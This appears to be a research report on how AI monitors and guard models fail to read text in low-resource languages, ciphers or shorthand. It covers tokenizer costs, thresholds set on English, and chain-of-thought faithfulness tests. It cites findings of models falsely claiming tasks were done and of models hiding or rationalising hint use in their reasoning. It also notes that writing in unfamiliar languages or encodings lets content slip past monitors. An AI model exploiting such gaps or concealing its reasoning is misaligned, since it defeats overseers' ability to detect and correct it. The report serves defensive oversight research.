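# Language and encoding gaps between AI monitors and the systems they oversee

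## How an AI monitor reads another system's text, and where it can fail

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads what another AI system writes and gives the text a suspicion score. The overseen system is often an agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, browses the internet and works through long tasks with no person following each step. Developers use monitors to notice when an agent makes a mistake, cheats or oversteps its permissions, so that a person or an automatic safeguard can intervene in time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

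Much of this monitoring relies on reading text, and language models do not read all text equally well. Languages differ in resource level, which is the amount of text available for training models. Scottish Gaelic is a low-resource language because it has little such text, while English has an enormous amount. Text can also be written in an encoding, which is any systematic rewriting of ordinary text, such as a cipher or a compressed notation. An overseen system may write in one of these forms because a user addressed it in Gaelic, because training has made its working notes less like ordinary prose, or because it is hiding something. A monitor that does well on plain English may then miss what the system wrote.

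### The text and the score

Monitors read three kinds of text. The chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Messages are what the system addresses to someone else, such as a user, another agent or a person reviewing its work. Code includes the programs the system writes and the commands it uses to act on a computer. Messages are written to please a reader, but a chain of thought usually isn't, because training usually rewards only the final answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the chain of thought to contain things that the answer would leave out, including an intent to misbehave. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor caught 95% of instances of two known cheats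 when it saw the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

A monitor typically gives each transcript a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores 100 transcripts that contain misbehaviour and 1,000 harmless ones, and 80 of the bad and 20 of the harmless score above the threshold. Its recall, the share of bad transcripts it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts it flags, is 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

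AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and one that ranks every bad case above every harmless one gets 1. That makes it useful for comparing monitors, but it can hide a gap between languages. If every Gaelic transcript scored 20 points lower than its English version, the Gaelic transcripts would keep the same ranking and the same AUC, but many of the bad ones would score below a threshold that the developer had set on English.

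### Why the monitor is often the weaker model

After OpenAI agents broke into the AI library Hugging Face in July 2026, one researcher who analysed the incident concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Using AI to monitor that activity costs money, because language models read and write text as tokens (words and pieces of words) and developers pay by the token. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost as the tokens it reads plus the tokens it writes, each at its own rate, and the rates differ about tenfold between classes of model. The cost also depends on how often the monitor rereads the transcript. Over a 100-message transcript, a monitor that reads each message once reads 100 messages, while one that starts again from the beginning at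 every new message reads 5,050.

Developers therefore run a cheaper check first. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text-matching rules settled 74.2% of an agent's steps, and only the rest went to GPT-4.1-mini at $0.0003 a step, which cuts the cost of a thousand steps from 30 cents to about 8. OpenAI's system, as described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, starts for some traffic with lightweight classifiers that examine the model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent takes over if the reviewer flags something. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the first screen clears. This sample can catch what the first screen misses, which is especially important for languages, because if that screen fails on Gaelic, the reviewer would otherwise never see the text.

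Besides cost, trust affects which model developers choose as a monitor. They call a model trusted if they judge it too weak, or too well tested, to be deceiving its overseers, and untrusted if they cannot assume this. A company's most capable model is usually the one it has had the least time to test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a 2023 design by Greenblatt and colleagues that combined weak trusted models, strong untrusted ones and costly human review, and did better than any of them alone. Anthropic monitors its internal agents with models weaker than the agents' own, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

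OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models generally make better monitors, though how much a weaker monitor loses varies a good deal with the task. On one test set in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors that followed a transcript message by message kept an AUC of at least 0.90 at sizes down to 2 billion parameters. On a set of injection cases, a monitor with instructions framed around actions fell from 0.98 at 27 billion parameters to 0.81 at 2 billion, while one with instructions framed around content scored only 0.58 to 0.71 at any size. An AUC of 0.81 does not show whether the small model failed to follow the text or followed it and drew the wrong conclusion, and translation can help only with the first problem.

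### Three ways to miss

A monitor with access to a system's text can miss misbehaviour because the text contains no evidence of it, because the monitor cannot recover the evidence that is there, or because it recovers the evidence but misjudges it.

The closest published match to this division is mathematical. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the output and Y for the property of the output that the monitor has to detect. They then ask how much accuracy an ideal monitor gains from reading Z as well as X. If δ is that gain, they prove that

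δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information: how much Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has the prompt. If the reasoning carries no such information, the right-hand side is zero and reading it cannot help any monitor, however clever.

Anwar and colleagues show that real monitors fall short of the ideal one by at most the sum of two errors. The information gap measures how far the monitor's prediction of what the system will do, given its reasoning, differs from what the system actually tends to do. The elicitation error measures how far the monitor's verdict on an output differs from the correct verdict. These errors correspond only roughly to failed recovery and misjudgement, because a monitor could translate a Gaelic sentence word for word and still fail to predict what the reasoning would lead to, which would count towards the information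 gap.

A monitor that reads a model's text can't see reasoning the model never wrote down, but hard reasoning is likely to leave a written trace. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A transformer can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as a token and reading it in again. Long chains of serial reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought, as Korbak and colleagues point out, though short ones need not. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found truly undetectable cases in tasks where the tools failed and the agent had only to claim that it had finished, a lie that takes little reasoning. The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down may also be growing. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought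 monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that better base models and some changes of architecture improve reasoning done without a chain of thought, and OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as a result.

The text may also lose evidence before the monitor reads it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) observes that several developers release only a summary of the reasoning to outsiders, and that a summary can drop the hedging and backtracking a monitor would need.

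A system that must write something down may still write it in a way that others cannot understand. Korbak and colleagues allow that a system could in principle give its tokens meanings that nobody else can decode, though they think current models keep to ordinary language by default because they learned from so much of it. A language gap can arise without any such private code. Guan and colleagues give the example of a system whose output is accurate but in French, and a monitor that does not know French. All the information may be there, but the monitor cannot use it.

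A monitor can misjudge a text even when it reads all of it. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) grade security analyses written by smaller open models. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. For one of the graded models, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's full grade was right 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across three graded models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. One wrong analysis that the jury accepted claimed that zero bytes inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim is false because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same zero byte. An independent human expert with the same material rejected this analysis.

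Giving a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records where the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it received the full chain of thought along with the same action log, it failed to flag 51%. A persuasive rationale may have misled the monitor, or the extra length may have made the relevant lines harder to find. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records.

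Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger source of error for now, because current models have little ability to hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI also reported seeing no sign of such hidden reasoning in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. But Anwar and colleagues' expectation concerns deliberate concealment, and a monitor's weakness in Gaelic produces an information gap even when nothing is concealed.

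### Legible is not the same as faithful

Legibility and faithfulness are different properties of a text, though the terms are often used interchangeably. Legibility is whether a given reader can understand the text, so it depends on who is reading. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, which is the same for every reader.

Illegibility and unfaithfulness can occur separately. Honest reasoning written in French is faithful, but a monitor that doesn't know French can't read it. If a model reaches an answer one way and then makes up a different justification in fluent English, the text is legible but unfaithful. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints to the answers into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining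 cases, there was no mention for a translator to find. The hint may still have left other traces in some of them, since later work by Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) argues that faithfulness can't yet be measured directly. It instead scores, from 0 to 4, whether the reasoning is legible to the person who wrote the prompt and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a foreign language can score 0 on the first and 4 on the second if an expert who translated it would find every step. Because legibility is judged for a human reader, it is a conservative measure for AI monitors, which may be able to read text that the user cannot.

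Researchers disagree about whether monitoring requires faithfulness. Guan and colleagues say it does not, so long as the monitor can predict the behaviour that matters. Li and colleagues agree that monitoring can work without faithfulness, but apply a stricter standard of evidence. In their second experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer and when it had not, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning had contributed to the answer.

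### Detection as a product

The three conditions can go into one line:

P(detection) = P(the evidence is in the text) × P(the monitor recovers the evidence, if it is there) × P(the monitor judges the evidence correctly, if the monitor recovers it).

A monitor that half understands a system's language might recover the meaning of the text with probability 0.6. If the system writes down the evidence in 90% of bad cases, and the monitor judges what it recovers correctly with probability 0.9, it detects 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486, or about 49%, of bad cases. Raising recovery to 0.9 would raise detection to 73%, while perfect judgement with the same poor reading would raise it only to 54%. Even with perfect reading, detection would reach only 81%, because the system leaves some evidence unwritten and the monitor still misjudges some of what it reads.

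This is a rough organising device. It ignores chance flags. A monitor that also flagged a random 5% of everything else would catch a few more bad cases, raising detection from 0.49 to 0.51. It also treats recovery as all or nothing, when a monitor may recover only half a sentence. Finally, it assumes that the text reaches a monitor, which is often untrue. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of one part of its internal traffic, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part.

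The table uses a harmless sentence to show how the form of a text changes where a monitor can fail. Rot13, in the third row, is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet.

| Form | Text | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| English | I will read the file again. | Misjudgement |
| Scottish Gaelic | Leughaidh mi am faidhle a-rithist. | Failed recovery |
| Rot13 | V jvyy ernq gur svyr ntnva. | Failed recovery |
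| Shorthand | f again | Missing evidence |

The English version is easy to read, but the monitor still has to work out whether the agent had permission to open that file. The Gaelic and the cipher carry the same content, and a capable enough monitor can recover all of it. However, a monitor may flag the cipher for looking secretive even when the sentence is innocent. The shorthand omits the verb, so "again" could mean reading the file, overwriting it or deleting it. Even a more capable monitor can't tell which unless the surrounding text or the agent's next command settles it.

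## Why monitors miss more in low-resource languages

A monitor's problems with a language like Gaelic start with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The model is then trained on little text in the language and learns to recognize harm mainly from examples translated from English. Finally, the developer may set the alarm threshold using only English data.

### Words in pieces

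Developers build a tokenizer by running a program that repeatedly merges the character sequences that most often occur together in a large body of text. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that hardly appears in that text stay split into several. Researchers call the average number of tokens per word "fertility". *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared six models and found English fertility between 1.26 and 1.37. The original tokenizer in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) averaged 2.05 tokens per Hindi word and 4.97 per Malayalam word.

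Grammar explains part of this, because one Malayalam word often expresses what takes several words in English. But it doesn't explain the results for Bashkir, a low-resource Turkic language spoken in Russia. Bashkir builds words much as Turkish does, yet fertility (the average number of tokens per word) varied widely between models in Bashkir and only a little in Turkish. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* attributes the difference to how little Bashkir text there is.

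More tokens make monitoring more expensive. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that token costs varied between languages by a factor of 2 to 15. A developer with a fixed budget could check fewer transcripts in languages with higher token costs.

High fertility is also associated with lower accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared the two for ten models in five subjects and found that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons, although only 24 of the results were statistically significant. In the 12 that remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. However, languages with high fertility usually have little training text too, so these figures don't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data.

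*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effects of the amount of training text and tokenization. It measured how strongly models' internal activity represents their role as an assistant in different languages. A language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, predicted this strength even after controlling for fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Fertility did not predict it after controlling for that share, though it still had a smaller association with how closely the representation matched the English one. The experiment did not involve monitors, but it suggests that the amount of training text matters more than how the tokenizer splits it.

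Developers can repair a tokenizer. The Indic project replaced its own and reduced fertility in Malayalam from 4.97 to 2.77. But in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), raising the share of Nepali in the tokenizer's training text did not lower fertility, because the step that splits text into words before merging did not count Nepali vowel signs as letters. It cut words apart at those signs, and the tokenizer could not have rejoined them however much Nepali text it was trained on.

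### Too little text in training

A monitor's base model can matter more than the training that turned it into a monitor. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. On matched questions in English and 13 other languages, every model was less accurate in each of the other languages than in English. The average drop was 1.6 points in Malay and 7.8 in Tamil.

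The average loss in Tamil obscures a large difference between models. The eight built on Qwen3.8 27B lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The weakness existed before the models were trained to make decisions, since Qwen3.8 without that training lost 21.4 points in Tamil, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 3.9. Developers who want a small trusted monitor therefore need to check how well the base model reads the language, which they can't learn from an English leaderboard.

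Fine-tuning can recover some of the lost performance. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on 24,000 English examples, it lost 19.6 points in Tamil. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with Tamil ones reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. None of their mixtures did much better. This limit may come from their training method rather than the base model. Qwen3.5 27B lost 16.3 points without tuning, and the two published decision models built on it lost an average of only 4.6. Their developers haven't disclosed the training mixture.

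### Examples of harm translated from English

Guard models are monitors trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Training them requires many labelled examples of harmful text, and most languages have few, so developers usually translate English ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA collected labelled examples in English and translated them into 12 languages. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) used another language model to translate theirs into 23 languages. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters, translates the examples into 13 high-resource languages drawn from those clusters, and relies on the similarity within each cluster to cover the rest.

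Training on translated examples teaches a guard model vocabulary, but the examples still describe harms that English speakers wrote about, in sentences that often follow the English closely. Du and colleagues found signs that such sentences are unusually easy for models. In all 23 comparisons, the models they tested answered the same questions more accurately when a language model had translated them than when a human had, which also means that machine-translated test sets overstate accuracy. A guard model trained on machine translations may be learning an easier form of the language than the one people write.

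People also mix languages and scripts. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, for example, and translated training data may contain none of this. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that test sets rarely include mixed-language text either, so developers largely don't know how often guard models fail on it.

### A threshold set on English

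A threshold that works in English can fail in other languages for two reasons, only one of which is easy to fix. Suppose a monitor's scores for English texts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless texts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%.

In a second language, harmful texts still score 3 on average, but harmless ones score 1, perhaps because unfamiliar words look suspicious. At the English threshold, recall stays at 75%, so a developer who checked only recall would not notice the problem. But false positives rise to 9%, or about 920 false alarms per 10,000 harmless texts instead of 100. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings false positives back to 1% but cuts recall to 37%.

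The monitor is worse at telling the two classes apart in this language than in English. Their average scores are 2 standard deviations apart instead of 3, and AUC has fallen from 0.98 to 0.92. No threshold can restore both the detection rate and the false-positive rate it had in English.

In a third hypothetical language, every score is one point lower than in English, so harmless texts average −1 and harmful ones 2. Recall at the English threshold is again 37%, but the averages are still 3 apart, and a threshold of 1.33 restores both English figures. The monitor's only problem is poor calibration, so the developer needs just enough labelled text to find the new threshold.

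| Language and threshold | Harmless average | Harmful average | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2.33 | 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% |
| Second language, 2.33 | 1 | 3 | 9% | 75% |
| Second language, 3.33 | 1 | 3 | 1% | 37% |
| Third language, 2.33 | −1 | 2 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Third language, 1.33 | −1 | 2 | 1% | 75% |

Real systems often have both problems. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxic-language classifier whose typical score for harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese. A separate threshold for each language would even out these errors, but the classifier would still do little better than guessing, because its AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

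Du and colleagues accepted a model's answer only if its confidence passed a threshold, chosen so that 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. With the same threshold, 90.6% of accepted answers were correct in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, where the error rate was twice that in English. Confidence was lower outside English, but it fell only about half as much as accuracy. Choosing new thresholds with 200 labelled examples per language brought the accuracy of accepted answers back to 94.7% on new questions. However, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English, so reaching 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

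*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports more hopeful results. The experiment started with a classifier that had learned from high-resource languages to detect harm using a model's internal activity, then added a few examples from one low-resource language. The paper reports results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful). With Gemma, F1 then averaged 0.912 in the language the examples came from and 0.908 in other low-resource languages, so the examples seem to have corrected something the languages shared. With Llama, F1 was 0.804 in that language and only 0.628 in the others.

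It can be hard to tell a threshold mismatch from lost discrimination using published figures. On a Bengali test set, *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard 4 agreed with a calibrated judge about as often as expected by chance (a kappa of 0.014, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The paper attributes this to a threshold mismatch, because the guard flagged 15.4% of texts and the judge put 15.8% in its strictest category of harm. But similar shares don't show that the two picked the same texts. If the guard merely had a higher threshold for harm, most of the texts it flagged would still be ones the judge considered unsafe, and agreement would normally be above chance. Lost discrimination is therefore probably part of the explanation.

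### Languages claimed and languages measured

By 2024, researchers had found that language models' safeguards weakened in low-resource languages, and developers have since released guard models that cover many more of them. Developers say that PolyGuard (2025) covers 17 languages and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) covers 119. Sabadin and colleagues tested both on HateCheck, an English test set for hate speech detection, and on its multilingual counterpart, which covers Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the cases, and the Hindi cases are written in Latin letters.

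They used two kinds of case. The first is implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. There were 138 to 145 of these per language. The second is harmless text that resembles hate, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The guard models scored at least 418 of these harmless cases per language. A system that reacts to particular words should do badly on both kinds, because the hateful cases lack those words and many of the harmless ones contain them.

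The study compared the models with the people who had labelled the cases when the test sets were built. These people's balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones, can be compared with AUC because random guessing scores 0.5 on both. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard in six of the languages.

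| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
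| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Both guards do fairly well in most of the European languages but come close to guessing in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although both languages are on PolyGuard's list of 17. Native speakers separated the same Arabic and Hindi cases well, so the text contained enough information to tell them apart. In Arabic, Qwen3Guard missed four times as much hate as PolyGuard, but the two had the same AUC. PolyGuard caught more only because it flagged far more cases, hateful or not.

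A larger model did not solve this. Sabadin and colleagues also ran a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. Across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, average AUC rose from 0.65 with the small version to 0.81 with the large one. It rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi, so the gap between these two and the other languages widened.

These results have several limits. Both guards were built to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, which is a different task from moderating hate speech. The implicit hate examples come from only about 20 sentence templates per language, so chance could produce a large gap between the best and worst languages, though the larger Qwen3Guard's gap was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. None of the 11 languages is truly low-resource, so the results probably understate the problem.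 All three authors are connected to Tuteliq, which sells the kind of detection they favour, though they tested none of its products.

Other tests show smaller gaps. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), from the developers of a competing guard, reports F1 scores out of 100 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages. PolyGuard scored 91.2 in English, 84.9 in Arabic and 74.6 in Indonesian. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, scored 92.1, 88.4 and 75.3. Guards do much better in Arabic here than on HateCheck, probably because they can recognise many toxic prompts from their vocabulary, a shortcut that HateCheck is designed to defeat.

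Multilingual training helps on RTP-LX. WildGuard, a guard trained on English examples, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 had an unusually small gap, with 50.0 in English and 46.6 in Arabic, but only because it did badly in both.

Singh and colleagues compared guards on another multilingual test, LinguaSafe. The F1 score of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 fell from 0.713 in English to 0.591 in Vietnamese and 0.526 in Thai. Qwen3Guard scored 0.759 in English, 0.779 in Vietnamese and 0.742 in Thai. NVIDIA's guard scored 0.719 in Vietnamese, slightly above its English score, although Vietnamese was not among its 12 training languages. Some of the ability to recognise harm therefore carries over to languages with no safety examples in the training data, at least where the base model handles the language well.

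Few of these results concern languages with very little text. *AprielGuard* (2025) tested its guard on machine translations into French, Canadian French, German, Japanese, Dutch, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Italian. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guards did best in English. Du and colleagues found some of the largest gaps on human translations of RTP-LX, where their decision models were 20 points less accurate at recognising toxicity in Thai than in English and 37 points less accurate in Swahili. A claim that a guard supports 119 languages covers only which languages it accepts, so developers still have to measure what it catches in each.

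### False alarms about harmless speakers

The same weaknesses also lead monitors to flag people who have done nothing wrong. A system that has learned to associate certain words with harm will also flag them in a friendly conversation. The best-documented case is in English. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. English has more training text than any other language, so more text alone won't prevent this kind of error.

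On HateCheck, PolyGuard flagged between 57% and 69% of the harmless cases in every language. These cases deliberately resemble hate, so the rate in ordinary conversation should be far lower. But some of them quote abuse to object to it, and a guard that flags these silences the targets of hate as well as the people who spread it. PolyGuard flagged harmless cases most often in Arabic, where it also missed more hate than in any other language except Hindi.

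A low false-alarm rate can be misleading on its own. All three guards flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate in it. A developer who looked only at false positives would conclude that the guards treated Hindi speakers best. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the hate, but with an AUC of 0.54, the share of harmless Hindi cases flagged would rise almost as fast.

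### Agents with users who don't write in English

Detecting hate speech differs from detecting misbehaviour by an AI agent, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) study more directly in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 monitors. Before an agent takes each step, the monitor reads the user's request, what the agent has done so far and the proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. The test used 1,220 labelled steps from simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The researchers translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else in English. Any change in a verdict therefore came from the language of the request or from random variation, which they estimated by making trivial changes to the spacing.

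Among the nine monitors with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5% of verdicts beyond random variation, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%. Rewording the request in English had less effect. Monitors trained specifically to judge agents were the least stable, and one of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili.

The type of error tended to depend on model size. Mid-sized open models blocked more harmless steps. Nemotron 3.5 30B, for instance, had 5.0 points more false positives in Amharic, with no significant loss of recall. Every significant loss of recall occurred in a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 54.0% of the unsafe steps in English and 7.4 points fewer in Amharic. Its false positives also fell by 1.4 points, so part of the loss may come from lower scores overall.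 But if its scores were normally distributed, a uniform drop large enough to explain the fall in false positives would have lowered recall by only about 2 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the model being worse at distinguishing unsafe steps from harmless ones, which a new threshold wouldn't fix.

The strongest monitors hardly changed with the language of the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages, and also when the researchers removed the request. It seems to have judged each step from the agent's history alone, so the test doesn't show how well it reads Swahili or Amharic.

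The average effect was small but concentrated in a few tasks. Translating a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that one monitor, TS-Guard, blocked from 12% to 92%. Long requests with several numbered tasks caused problems for several monitors. Because the 1,220 steps came from only 58 requests, the margins of error are probably wider than the paper reports. Both authors work for a security company, Kontext, and neither reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two language models and back-translation to check the requests. They did not test repairs such as translating the request before the monitor reads it or setting a threshold for each language.

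In all of these tests, the agent's reasoning and actions were in English. Some monitors seem to have reacted to the mismatch between the translated request and the English reasoning, because their verdicts changed more often when the reasoning repeated the original English request. If the agent also reasoned in Amharic, the mismatch would disappear, but the monitor would have much more Amharic to read.

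## Whether reasoning written in other languages still reveals what drove the answer

Unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reveal what drove the answer, is of little use even to a monitor that reads Amharic perfectly. Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. Hint tests, like Anthropic's 2025 experiment, check whether the reasoning mentions a suggested answer that the model used. Corruption tests damage the model's written reasoning and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

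The hint test and the corruption test were first used in English, and in 2026 they seemed to give opposite results in other languages. *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues) used a hint test and found that the reasoning almost never contains an honest account of the hint. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues) used a corruption test and found that answers to factual questions depend more on the written reasoning in low-resource languages than in English.

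### Misleading hints in 13 languages

Onyame and colleagues tested 16 models in 13 languages on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was A and a hint pointed to C. The simple hint gave C directly. The complex hint set A=0, B=1, C=2 and D=3, and gave the correct answer as the letter for the remainder when K + Q is divided by 4.

When models chose C, the hinted answer, a reported 95.9% of their reasoning traces were unfaithful, meaning that the trace hid, distorted or rationalised the hint's influence. This rate doesn't show how often the hint worked. If a model followed the hint on 50 questions out of 1,000 and 48 of those traces were unfaithful, the rate would be 96%, but fewer than 5% of all its transcripts would be unfaithful. The complex hint persuaded fewer models to choose C, but the traces of those that did were usually still unfaithful.

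An unfaithful trace can also mention the hint openly. The project's summary attributes 67% of failures to "procedural exploitation", where the model discusses the hint but invents a procedure that leads to C. In one example, Qwen3-32B worked out from the chemistry that the answer was A. It then noted that the question didn't define K or Q, set both to 1 for contrived reasons, and submitted C. A reader can easily see that the hint changed the answer. If the 67% applies to all the unfaithful traces, at most about a third of them failed to mention the hint.

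The complex hint is flawed because its mapping stops at D and gives no values for K and Q. Continuing the alphabet gives K=10 and Q=16, which add to 26 and leave a remainder of 2, or C. The researchers presumably intended this reading, but a model has to guess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried it first and got C. It then tried three others, got D, A and C, and treated the two Cs as confirmation. Some of the invented procedures may therefore reflect an unclear question more than a tendency to deceive.

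Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, used a similar hint in English but added "and so on" to the mapping so that it defined every letter. They tested 11 models, using only questions that each model could usually answer without a hint. With simple hints, the share of answers that followed the hint without disclosing it was 3 to 38 percentage points above the rate at which models chose the same option with no hint. With complex hints, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and Hao counted a written calculation as disclosure, while Onyame and colleagues counted many traces that mentioned the hint as unfaithful. Part of the difference between the two papers' results therefore comes from the hint's wording and the scoring, not the language.

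### Does the language make a difference?

An average across 13 languages can't show that language matters without a comparison with English that uses the same hints, models and scoring. Onyame and colleagues report the strongest failures in low-resource languages but describe most combinations of model and language as close to the maximum, which leaves little room for languages to differ.

Failure rates can be just as high in English. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran hint tests on three small models with English questions. The tests labelled at least 80% of traces unfaithful for every model and type of hint, and nearly all for some hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found much lower rates in 12 open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The failure rate in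 English can therefore range from about 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the hint and the scoring.

The scoring method alone can substantially change measured faithfulness rates. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that overall rates differed by 12.9 points between classifiers, and by 43.4 points for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. One classifier counted any mention of the hint as faithful, while another required the reasoning to treat the hint as a reason for the answer.

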